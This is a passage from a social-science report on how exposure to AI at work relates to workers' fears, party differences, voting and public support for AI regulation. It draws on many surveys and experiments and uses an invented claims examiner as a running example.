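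Older research on automation found that computers and robots displaced people from routine work, meaning tasks with steps clear enough to write down, and so reduced the number of middle-wage jobs in factories and offices. Jobs that score higher on older measures for robots and routine manual work tend to score lower on Eloundou and colleagues' measure. A welder would rank high on the robot measures and low on theirs, and a technical writer the other way round. Ruth is exposed to both kinds of automation because her paperwork is also routine.

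A worker who disagrees with her exposure score may be right. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and that the scores gave barbers fairly high exposure. Human raters and GPT-4 also had trouble scoring tasks where a regulation or custom calls for human judgement. The scores measure what the technology could do, not what the law allows, so Ruth's human-review rule might save her job without changing her score.

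The scores are also old. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, complain that policy analysts still rely on ratings from early 2023. They describe a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the same instructions with three newer models and got average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues also review work by Frank and colleagues, who found that rival exposure measures correlate weakly with one another, sometimes negatively, and that none predicts unemployment risk well alone. Meanwhile, AI has improved a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in October 2025. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for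 its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Measured exposure is a rough guide. Language models apply more to desk work than to manual work, and of the findings on exposure, this one matters most for politics and is the least likely to be an accident of method.

### Does fear follow the scores?

Workers' felt exposure to AI broadly follows their exposure scores, though less neatly than the scores would suggest. Jacobs, who is based partly at Google DeepMind, surveyed workers in mid-2026 with the company's support. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, against 29% of manual and service workers. With robots, manual and service workers would have felt more exposed.

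Some of that 11-point gap probably reflects differences between countries. A quarter of Jacobs's sample is Indian, and because he could reach Indians only online, 84% of the Indian respondents were white-collar. They were also more worried about automation than respondents in the other three countries, so pooling all four makes white-collar workers look more worried. The categories are broad too, with "white-collar" including sales staff and farm owners.

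Education makes less difference than either the old or the new measures imply. In its 2024 Risks that Matter survey, the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. About 35% thought it likely or very likely, though the figure would be lower if it included people who could not choose an answer. The share was much the same for people with little schooling, a secondary education or a degree. It varied far more between countries, and was above 50% in Turkey and South Korea but about 20% in Estonia and Austria.

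Workers at different education levels may report similar levels of worry for different reasons. Those without degrees may have a longstanding, general insecurity about machines and employers, while graduates worry about chatbots in particular. That would fit Gallup's series, in which American graduates' worry caught up with that of other workers after ChatGPT appeared. The OECD first asked about AI tools in 2024, so its data cannot show whether the same happened elsewhere.

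Another European survey seems to contradict Jacobs. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, carried out in spring 2025 for research led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel. Respondents said whether generative AI was a threat to their job security, an opportunity, or both, and on average about a third gave each answer. In Britain, 58% of self-described working-class people saw a threat, against 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. In all eight countries, people over 30 saw a threat more often than younger people did, whereas in Jacobs's data younger workers thought replacement more likely than older ones did.

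Jacobs asked whether AI would replace the respondent's job, while Stoeckel's team asked whether AI was bad news for it. The same worker could answer yes to one question and no to the other. A 26-year-old analyst who uses a chatbot all day may think it quite likely that software will do her present job by 2036 and still expect AI to help her career. A 55-year-old warehouse worker may doubt that AI can do the physical work and still expect nothing good from it.

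Whether people use AI probably explains part of this. In Britain, 48% of people who did not use generative AI saw it as a threat, compared with 21% of those who did, and the University of Exeter calls this the strongest divide in all eight countries. Jacobs found a related pattern in Denmark and especially India, where people who used AI at work expected more automation of their own jobs but less harm to society. Neither result shows that using AI makes people less worried, because those who already dislike it have reason to avoid it and many manual workers have no occasion to use it.

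British women saw a threat more often than men (41% against 34%), and most of the other countries had a gap in the same direction. Workers who fear AI therefore fall into different groups. Asking about likelihood finds more young office workers, while asking about threat finds more older, working-class people and non-users. A campaigner who treats them as one group will overestimate how much they have in common.

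### Party differences and what explains them

Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, examined whether one American party's supporters are more exposed than the other's. They used the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveys many of the same workers repeatedly, and analysed 34,749 responses from 17,369 employed people in 2024 and 2025. They gave each person the Eloundou score for their occupational group. They counted Independents with the party they had last named, and dropped people who had only ever called themselves Independent. This removed about a third of the responses, and the people dropped may well be those whose votes are easiest to change.

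Democrats' jobs were slightly more exposed to AI than Republicans'. At the end of 2025, the average exposure score was 0.459 for Democrats and 0.433 for Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was similar in every wave. When Bloom and Makridis compared people of similar background and education in the same industry, the difference nearly disappeared.

They found the same with use. Democrats were more likely to use AI at work at least a few times a week, by 27.8% to 22.5% in the last quarter of 2025. Pooling all the waves, the Democratic lead depended heavily on whom they compared:

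| What the comparison holds constant | Democrats' lead in frequent AI use |
|---|---|
| Only the date of the survey | 4.8 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| Broad occupation | 1.6 points |
| Education | 0.8 points |
| All of these, plus age, sex, race and family | −2.1 points |

Suppose Ruth is a Democrat. The top row compares people like her with all Republicans, including roofers and truck drivers, so it reflects the fact that 57% of the Democrats in the sample had finished college, compared with 30% of the Republicans. Controlling for occupation and industry removes that difference and comes close to comparing Ruth with a Republican examiner at another insurer. In that comparison, the Democrat uses AI slightly less. Bloom and Makridis conclude that party differences in AI use come from where people work and what skills they have, and have little to do with ideology.

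The controlled comparison is a good answer to whether being a Democrat makes someone take up AI, but it is less relevant to coalitions. If a Democratic senator's voters hold exposed jobs, the senator will hear about it, whether or not the voters' degrees explain the pattern. The uncontrolled figures are therefore the right ones for predicting which party will feel more pressure. These figures are also small.

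Democrats and Republicans felt about equally threatened. Among Democrats, 14.1% thought it somewhat or very likely that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 13.1% of Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' exposure scores were also close, so there was little reason to expect a larger gap.

That may be changing. In a revised abstract, Bloom and Makridis report that a 4.2-point party gap in perceived displacement had opened by the first quarter of 2026, and that it is the only party difference not explained by sorting by education and occupation. They don't name the party that worries more in the abstract. The timing matches the rise in Gallup's employee survey, so one party's supporters must account for more of the rise than the other's.

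The elite-cues account roughly predicts a gap that appears within a few months of politicians beginning to take sides, while people's jobs and degrees stay much the same. Layoffs or hiring freezes in industries where one party's supporters cluster could also produce the gap. A single quarter of data is too little to choose between these explanations or to be sure that the gap will last.

### Robots and votes

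The best-known evidence that automation changes elections concerns industrial robots. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) estimated how exposed each of 722 American local labour markets was to these robots. They multiplied the share of local workers in each industry by the number of robots per thousand workers that the industry had added nationally between 2011 and 2015, then summed the results. An area with many car plants therefore scored high without any count of the robots there. They then compared these scores with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

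Counties more exposed to robots swung further towards Trump. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung about 1.3 percentage points more than one at the 25th. More exposed counties also had fewer graduates and higher unemployment. When Frey and colleagues controlled for these differences and for race, manufacturing, offshoring and Chinese imports, and compared only counties in the same state, the gap fell to about 0.4 points.

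Some local problem might have led separately to more robots and more Trump votes. To guard against this, they recalculated exposure using each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before the robots were introduced, and got an estimate of about 0.9 points. An estimate based on robot adoption in Europe was too imprecise to be informative once they added all the controls. They roughly calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot exposure had stayed at its earlier level. Trump won each state by less than a point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

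These results describe places, so they cannot show whether the extra Trump voters were displaced welders, welders who feared they would be next, or local business owners who had lost the welders as customers. Frey and colleagues also had no measure of felt exposure.

Bloom and Makridis cite that study alongside Anelli and colleagues on voting in Western Europe and Petrova and colleagues on how politicians respond to robots. They note that American work of this kind generally found Republican-voting areas to be more exposed. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, also cite Anelli and colleagues, among several studies that found workers at risk of automation more likely to support radical-right parties.

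AI may not repeat the pattern. The robots mainly displaced factory workers without degrees, a group that was already moving towards the Republicans. Graduates' work is the most exposed to language models, and graduates in the Gallup sample lean Democratic. If many exposed workers already vote for the more left-wing party and live in places where it wins, the same anger would change fewer results, or would show up in primaries instead of general elections. The robots had also already cut jobs and wages by the time people voted, whereas an exposure score describes what might happen, and voters may react differently to a layoff than to a forecast of one.

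Others argue that anger about automation may have more to do with status than with income, which would help explain why generous welfare states have not prevented it. Office workers have plenty of status to lose. Jacobs asked people how they intended to vote and found no significant link between expecting to lose one's job to AI and supporting a right-wing or populist party. That held both for workers who valued their job mainly for its pay and for those who valued its purpose, company or standing. But Jacobs surveyed individuals at one point in time, before any large wave of AI layoffs, while Frey and colleagues studied change in places where the losses had already happened. The null result makes an existing AI backlash unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about a future one.

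Parties matter as well, because voters worried about AI need a party that takes up their concern. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify what politicians said about AI and work in about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Radical-right parties mostly sided with the mainstream right in presenting AI as an opportunity and calling for investment, even though voters at risk from automation are part of their base. Radical-left parties pushed hardest for restriction, and greens split evenly between restriction and support for adoption. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties of the same kind, so some of these positions may change after an election. Radical-right parties could also turn against AI if they thought it would win votes, but few had done so by 2026. In most of these countries, a worker who wanted AI restrained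 would have found the clearest support on the radical left.

### Whether the worried form a bloc

People who fear for their jobs would be a voting bloc if there were many of them, they wanted the same thing, and neither party could take them for granted.

Even by the strictest of these survey questions, about one American worker in seven feels exposed to AI. But the wording affects both how many workers are counted as exposed and which ones, as the disagreement between Jacobs and Stoeckel's team over age and class suggests. These surveys don't show that this worry decides anyone's vote.

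Until 2025 the worry was about as common among Democrats as among Republicans, so a bill to protect workers from AI could draw support from anxious constituents in every district. But when worried people are split evenly between the parties and already have other reasons for voting as they do, neither party gains much by courting them as a group. If the 4.2-point gap persists and grows, one party would have more reason to take up the issue, and bipartisan bills would become harder to pass.

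The case for treating workers who fear replacement as a political bloc looks weakest on policy, because they do not clearly share a demand. The OECD's respondents who feared replacement were keener than others on robot taxes and less keen on retraining, but the connection between fear and policy views can be loose. In Jacobs's data, people who thought AI more likely to take their job tended to expect it to do less harm to their country's politics, and this held in seven of nine broad occupational groups. Among people who expected to be replaced and who valued their job mainly for its purpose, its company or its status, roughly half thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry. People who believe that are unlikely to join a campaign to restrict AI. In Britain, where Jacobs asked more questions, fear of replacement went with support for redistribution only among some kinds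 of worker, and it had no clear link to thinking the system is rigged.

The results changed when Jacobs looked at people who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry. They were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. In Britain they were also more likely to think the economic and political system was rigged, and some were more in favour of redistribution. Jacobs warns that the link with pessimism may come partly from people answering a series of similar questions in a similar way, and that none of the results show cause and effect. Still, they suggest that expecting AI to hurt others in the same line of work is a better guide to someone's politics than expecting to be replaced oneself. Ruth may look for another job if she thinks only her own employer is about to buy the software, but if she thinks every insurer will, she and every other examiner have a reason to want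 a law.

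## Surveys of who supports regulation, and why

Workers like Ruth have reasons to want a law on AI, but people do not always support what would help them. To learn whether workers who feel threatened by AI want regulation more than others do, a researcher has to ask the same people how threatened they feel and whether they support regulation, then compare the answers. Most pollsters publish the two results separately.

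In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They asked about people's work, politics and views of AI, and how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI "requires regulation". The average level of agreement was 5.3, with country averages ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

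### Occupation, risk and knowledge

Lundgren and Tallberg used a regression to estimate how support for regulation varies with each characteristic when the others are held constant. People who saw AI mainly as a risk to society scored 0.63 of a point higher than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Being over 65 rather than under 35 was associated with a difference of about the same size, as was having a high rather than a low level of education or income. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 higher than the rest. Political ideology made no detectable difference.

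The knowledge result is less impressive than it sounds. To count as knowledgeable, a person had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as something people fear from AI, so everyone who counted had already heard one argument for regulation.

Occupation made no detectable difference either. Professionals and managers, skilled non-manual workers and manual workers all scored within a tenth of a point of people outside the labour force, and the margins of error are consistent with a gap of at most about a quarter of a point. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about losing jobs is widespread rather than concentrated in particular groups. They may be right, but the result would look the same if worry were concentrated and had no effect on people's views of regulation.

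Lundgren and Tallberg's occupational groups are too broad to reveal much about felt exposure. They put professionals and managers in one group, so a translator who has lost half her clients to AI is counted with a head teacher who expects to stay in the job until retirement. Even a detailed list of occupations would miss differences in felt exposure between people who do the same job.

The regression could also hide an effect of people's work because it controls for how much risk they see in AI. If a worker thinks AI is dangerous because it threatens her job, then her job has affected her view of regulation, but the whole effect is counted as an effect of perceived risk. Leaving perceived risk out would show how much occupation matters in total, though the occupational groups would still be too broad to capture felt exposure.

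Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how they expected AI to affect them personally, and used the answers in a conjoint experiment. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, and their rules were either governmental or private and either national or international. People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They preferred governmental to private rules, and international to national rules, by only about three points each.

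Before the workplace comparisons, respondents read that AI was replacing people in call centres, warehouses, accounting, translation and programming. They then said whether they expected workplace AI to affect them, and whether the effect would be good or bad. Those who expected a bad effect favoured safety over innovation more strongly than those who expected a good one.

This is the closest the survey comes to testing felt exposure, and it supports the idea that people who feel threatened want stricter rules. But a bad effect could mean having one's breaks timed by software as well as being laid off. People who expected no effect skipped the question, so pessimists can be compared only with optimists. The same pattern also appeared for policing and warfare, where people's jobs are rarely at stake. Some respondents are probably pessimistic about AI in general, and job threat may add little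 to that.

### Wanting rules and wanting AI to stop

Perceived risk was only weakly related to support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's data, with a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences between countries explain some of this, since Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it. But even within countries, people who called AI neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation less than the optimists did. Many people seem to think AI is good but needs rules.

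Perceived risk is much more strongly related to support for regulation when the question is about stopping AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with severe frontier rules, namely slowing AI development and banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Perceived risk was the average of four other ratings, of whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations.

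The correlation between perceived risk and support was 0.60 for slowing AI and 0.64 for the bans. On seven-point scales, among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with about 0.5 points more support for slowing AI and 0.6 points more for bans. Demographics alone explained at most 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

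This appears to be good evidence for the risk-perception account, but it has weaknesses. Someone who agrees that AI will probably cause extinction is already close to supporting a ban, so the two answers are hardly independent. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which strengthens the correlation between two sets of agree-or-disagree questions. And though none of the risk statements mentions work, a respondent could agree that AI may harm her personally because she expects to be laid off. Bullock and colleagues did not ask about job loss, so they could not compare it with the other harms.

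The contrast with Lundgren and Tallberg's 0.11 may come partly from these differences in method, or from the choice of countries. But evidence from heavy users of AI points the same way. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025 (Anthropic 2026). About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than the general public about every harm listed, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. *Proceed with Caution*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, likewise reports that people who are familiar with AI fear it less but want regulation just as much.

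Fear seems to matter more for how strict people want AI rules to be than for whether they want any. A bill to pause AI development would depend heavily on frightened supporters, while a bill requiring audits could win over people who use AI all day and like it.

Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. Education and income were both associated with more support for regulation in general, but the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller in the group with all three. Professionals and managers tend to have high measured exposure to AI, and they may want it regulated while still hoping to gain from it. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance and treat it as exploratory.

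**Trust in government.** Fear may also produce less support for rules among people who doubt that rules would work. Bullock and colleagues found that people with more trust in government were more supportive of both slowing and banning AI. Two of the three questions behind their measure of trust asked whether governments *could* regulate AI. When they used only the question about trust itself, the relationship with support for slowing AI was half as strong, so confidence that regulation is feasible may matter more than general trust in government. Such confidence is limited in the United States, where 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well in a September 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

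**Fear of replacement.** Of these surveys, the OECD's 27-country survey gives the most direct evidence on personal job threat and policy. Self-interest explains why people who feared replacement were keener on robot taxes, which make it more expensive for an employer to replace someone. Their weaker support for retraining is harder to explain, because retraining would be for them. They may doubt that a course would lead to a job as good as the one they have. They may also want to keep that job, as a fifth of Jacobs's respondents did even when offered more than their salary. In either case, a programme that offers retraining in place of restrictions may disappoint the workers who feel most threatened.

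### Which fears come first

Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey. About 64% of respondents worried about it, compared with 56% who worried that people would come to depend on AI to think for them and 52% about misinformation. Job loss ranked first among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. Respondents mentioned misuse by people, such as criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, more often than AI "going rogue."

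The 64% is a high estimate because Anthropic gave people a list of 20 possible harms, asked them to flag the ones that concerned them, and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The job question also did not separate people's own jobs from everyone else's, which probably explains why the figure is about twice the share of workers most pollsters found in 2026 to be worried about their own jobs.

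Worry about job loss was nearly ten points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had not gone beyond high school. Anthropic attributes this to AI doing work closer to what postgraduates do. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. Since heavy users are also more likely to be graduates, education and use seem to have opposite effects on worry, and measured exposure alone cannot explain both patterns.

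Job loss ranked lower when people rated how much each harm worried them. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 16 concerns for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most, by a clear margin, and job loss fell in a cluster of lesser worries with similar scores. One possible reason for the disagreement with Anthropic's count is that a worry many people hold mildly will rank high on a count and lower on an average of intensity, but the two lists and samples also differ.

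Clearer Thinking's survey found the same gap between personal and social concern as the polls on jobs did. About 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a poll that asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. This is about the most direct comparison available between the two fears, but it does not measure how much either one affects policy views. A voter may worry more about the economy and still want the government to address loss of control first, because it is harder to reverse.

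Other polls did not make respondents choose between goals. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said that protecting American workers should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Labow reports similar shares of Democrats and Republicans for both. Because respondents could rate both goals as important, the poll cannot show which they would choose if a bill could contain only one. It does suggest that a coalition would lose little public support by asking for both.

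People can agree that a danger is real without treating it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the online magazine The Argument. About 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, while 2% did both. That 2% is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among voters who did not expect it, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. The figures are rounded, so the small difference between the groups may not be real. Either people answered the extinction question casually, or their belief hardly affects how they vote.

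The Argument's poll also covered bans on automation, a strict kind of use rule. Voters opposed them in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing. There are far too few software engineers for their own votes to explain the result for their industry. Other voters presumably see jobs in both industries as already under threat and want to protect them, which fits the sociotropic account better than self-interest.

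### Sponsors and question wording

Most organisations that pay for AI polls have some interest in the results. Anthropic wants Congress to require independent testing of frontier models, and it ended its poll announcement by promoting its own policy proposals. It also benefits from the finding that people worry less once they use AI. Its finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI develops is more credible because it is the least flattering to the company. The Argument sells its detailed results to subscribers, so it has an incentive to find something startling. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and Third Way both use polls to recommend policies to politicians.

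Some polls are meant to find persuasive language. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacks a report on AI and the cost of living by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. It points to the report's last slide, which covers the rhetoric on AI that wins Democrats more votes. The criticism is partly fair, though ITIF, a technology think tank that usually opposes strict rules, has a stake too. But a campaign's pollster needs accurate answers as much as anyone. The greater risk is in which questions the firm asks and which answers it publishes.

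Wording can move a result even when nobody intends it to. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports on a national poll from Vanderbilt University, and Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports on one by Fox News. Someone could quote any row of this table as the share of Americans who want AI regulated:

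| Source | What people judged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, May 2026 | Whether it is extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whether the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March 2026 | Whether the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
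| Axios, March 2026 | Whether they favour regulating AI | 61% of Republicans, 56% of Democrats |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whether slowing AI for safety is among the three best ways to make it benefit humanity | 27% |

The two Anthropic figures come from the same people in the same few weeks. For the lower one, respondents could choose only three options, and many preferred others, such as making companies legally liable for harm (47%), so it does not mean that 73% opposed slowing AI. The difference between the figures shows how much support depends on whether regulation has to compete with other options.

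The party gap changes direction between polls. Republicans were five points more likely than Democrats to favour regulation in Vanderbilt's poll, but 11 points less likely to want government involvement in Anthropic's. Republicans may favour restraining technology companies but oppose the government helping to develop AI, though nobody has asked the same sample both questions.

Support for compensation depends just as much on the details. The Argument's poll found that voters would back a universal basic income or guaranteed jobs if AI caused widespread harm. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that people might be picturing anything from $15,000 to $50,000 a year.

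### How much support a worry can account for

Suppose a pollster published support for a bill separately for people who feel threatened by AI at work and people who don't. In this invented example, 27% of those polled feel threatened, and 77% of them support the bill, compared with 70% of the others. Total support is 27% of 77 plus 73% of 70, or about 72%. If the threatened group had supported the bill only as much as everyone else, the total would have been 70%, so their extra support adds about 2 points.

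In general, a worry's contribution to support is roughly the share of people who hold it multiplied by the gap in support between those who do and those who don't. In this example, that is 0.27 × 7, or 1.9 points. Threatened people make up 29% of the bill's supporters, but their worry contributes much less than that because most of them would have supported the bill anyway.

A common worry can contribute more to overall support for regulation than a rare one, even if the rare one is linked to a larger difference in support. If 70% of people worry about jobs across society and are 15 points more supportive than those who don't, that worry contributes 10.5 points. If 20% fear a catastrophe and are 25 points more supportive, that fear contributes 5. Adding these contributions together would count some support more than once, because many people have more than one of these worries.

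Polls can put an upper limit on how much personal job threat adds to support for regulation. The 27% of workers who were worried in Gallup's August 2026 poll are about 17% of all adults. If 70% of adults want more regulation, including every worried worker, then about 64% of the other adults want it too, and the worry adds at most 6 points. The same reasoning gives a limit of just under 14 points for Annenberg's broader question about jobs or hours. The actual contributions are probably far lower, because a few hundred worried respondents are very unlikely to be unanimous.

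This evidence does not show that worry causes the extra support. Fordham and Kleinberg's objection about trade applies here too, since a general dislike of AI could produce both the worry and the support.

Age and other differences between people can hide an effect of job worry on support for regulation, as well as create the appearance of one. In Vanderbilt's poll, young people were much more worried about their job security than people of retirement age, yet support for regulation was nearly the same, at 56% of those under 30 and 58% of those 65 and over. Personal job threat may still matter, because older people tend to support AI regulation more for other reasons, as Lundgren and Tallberg found, and few of them have a job to lose. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,840 registered voters, reports more support for regulation among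 those who had voted than among those who had not. Age may also explain this difference, since people who vote are older on average.

The invented example can be split by age. Half the people are young, and 44% of them feel threatened; the other half are old, and 10% of them feel threatened. In each age group, support for regulation is 11 points higher among the threatened, at 75% against 64% for the young and 85% against 74% for the old. The totals are the same as before, with 27% feeling threatened and support at 77% among them and 70% among the rest. The overall gap is only 7 points because the threatened are mostly young, and young people support regulation less. Taking age into account raises the contribution of feeling threatened to overall support from 2 points to 3.

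A regression can make this correction for age and anything else the researcher has measured, but not for characteristics nobody asked about. Lundgren and Tallberg's model, with all its variables, explained only 15% of the variation in support. The calculation also leaves out self-interest that works through other people, as when Ruth's retired mother comes to believe AI is bad for the country because of Ruth's fears.

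## Experiments that raise the threat of job loss

Frightened workers may differ from calm ones in ways that surveys don't measure, so a survey can't show whether fear makes people want regulation. Golin and Rauh surveyed some American workers without giving them any information. Those who saw no chance of losing their job to automation within ten years favoured an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing it favoured about a third. Golin and Rauh warn against reading this difference as an effect of fear. People who find it hard to adapt may both fear automation and want a larger welfare state for that reason, in which case calming their fear wouldn't change their views on tax.

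A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who reads the alarming information. The readers and the comparison group then contain roughly equal shares of people who adapt slowly, union members, Democrats and people who dislike computers.

These experiments measure the effect of a message about job loss, which may be much smaller than the effect of fearing job loss. Suppose a message makes five in every hundred readers newly afraid for their jobs, and that fear leads one in five of them to support a rule. Support then rises by one percentage point. If about half the public already supported the rule, a researcher would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that rise. Most experiments on AI and automation have had between a few hundred and a few thousand people per group, so a finding of "no effect" usually means that any effect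 was too small to detect.

### Telling workers about their own risk

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three of the earliest experiments. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers for automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the larger risk to jobs.

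Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia note in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) that the information changed Zhang's participants' factual beliefs about the automation of jobs in general and of their own jobs, but not their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh interpret the same results more cautiously, as inconclusive about policy preferences.

Golin and Rauh's own experiment gave participants more personal information. All 4,284 estimated their own risk, and half then saw that estimate next to the average answer that people in their narrow occupation had given to the same question in a May 2020 survey. If Ruth had said 30% and the average for claims examiners was 55%, she would get bad news, because the average was 25 points above her estimate. The same average would be good news for a colleague who had said 80%. Some participants read that the number came from economists at the University of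 Oxford, and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs. The second description had a somewhat larger effect on views about redistribution.

Bad news changed workers' views more than good news did. Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above their own estimate wanted an average tax rate about 4 points higher, and the basic income they wanted more than doubled. Workers who got bad news also became more supportive of government-funded retraining, more likely to place themselves on the left, and more likely to say they would join a union. They did not become more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. They also became less keen to vote in the next presidential election, a possible problem for candidates who campaign on fear of automation.

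The 4-point effect is less than half what the comparison between calm and frightened workers would predict. In that comparison, the preferred tax rate rises by at least 18 points as perceived risk goes from zero to 100%, so a 50-point increase in perceived risk should raise it by about 9 points. The effect may be smaller partly because some people didn't believe the figure, and partly because random assignment removes other differences between frightened and calm people.

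Very few people can have been told of a gap as large as 50 points. Such a gap is possible only in an occupation whose average was at least 50%, and in Golin and Rauh's survey even the most worried broad occupations, such as food preparation and transport, averaged just under half. Most workers received milder information, which presumably had a smaller effect.

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tried to reassure people about job loss instead of raising the threat. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the American and German labour forces. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and over a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. One randomly chosen group read about a multi-country study that found no net job loss from robots. Another read that robots had reduced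 low-skilled workers' share of employment.

The second message did little, probably because around 90% of respondents already expected unequal effects. The reassuring message reduced worry about national unemployment by 0.15 of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the median level of worry to about the 44th percentile. The effect had not faded by the time of a follow-up survey.

The effect on policy views depended on people's earlier views of technology. Optimists came to want less government intervention, and people with neutral views moved slightly the other way. Pessimists' policy views did not change, although pessimists accounted for most of the fall in worry about national unemployment. The less pessimistic respondents were the ones whose worry about their own jobs and about inequality changed. The pessimists' response fits poorly with the sociotropic account, which implies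 that those who became less worried about the country should have wanted less intervention. However, pessimism was not randomly assigned, and pessimists may distrust employers for reasons that one study about robots wouldn't change.

### Restrictions and compensation

Golin and Rauh asked about taxes, benefits and unions, but not about restricting the technology. Researchers who did ask have mostly found that the threat of job loss affects support for restrictions more than support for compensation.

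Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that giving workers in Spain information about technological risks increased their support for measures to slow technological change, but not for compensation. They also report that most people thought well of new technology at work and few wanted to slow it down, so support for slowing it rose from a low level.

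Heinrich and Witko used their news stories about routine and white-collar work to test support for AI regulation directly. On average, readers' views differed only modestly from those of a placebo group. Readers who knew more about technology responded strongly and as the researchers had predicted, favouring regulation most when the story was about their own type of work.

One explanation is that a reader needs some knowledge of AI to connect a news story to her own job. Ruth may read that AI is changing white-collar work and think of lawyers, but if she has seen a chatbot summarise a medical file, she will think of herself. This would fit Mansfield and Mutz's argument about trade, that self-interest has only a weak effect on opinion because people have trouble connecting their own circumstances to policy. But Heinrich and Witko could not assign knowledge at random, so other differences between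 people may explain the result. Knowledgeable people may be better at guessing what a researcher expects, or may already have better-formed views on regulation that the news strengthens.

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. That matches the OECD's finding that people who feared replacement were more supportive of robot taxes than of retraining.

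Battiston and colleagues also mention work on elections by Borwein and colleagues, which found that technological change did not move voters towards candidates who promised to protect workers in the way that offshoring did. People may want a limit on AI but not choose a candidate because of it. Perhaps politicians can more easily offer a remedy for offshoring because an employer who moves a plant abroad has visibly made a decision.

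### Telling people about the economy

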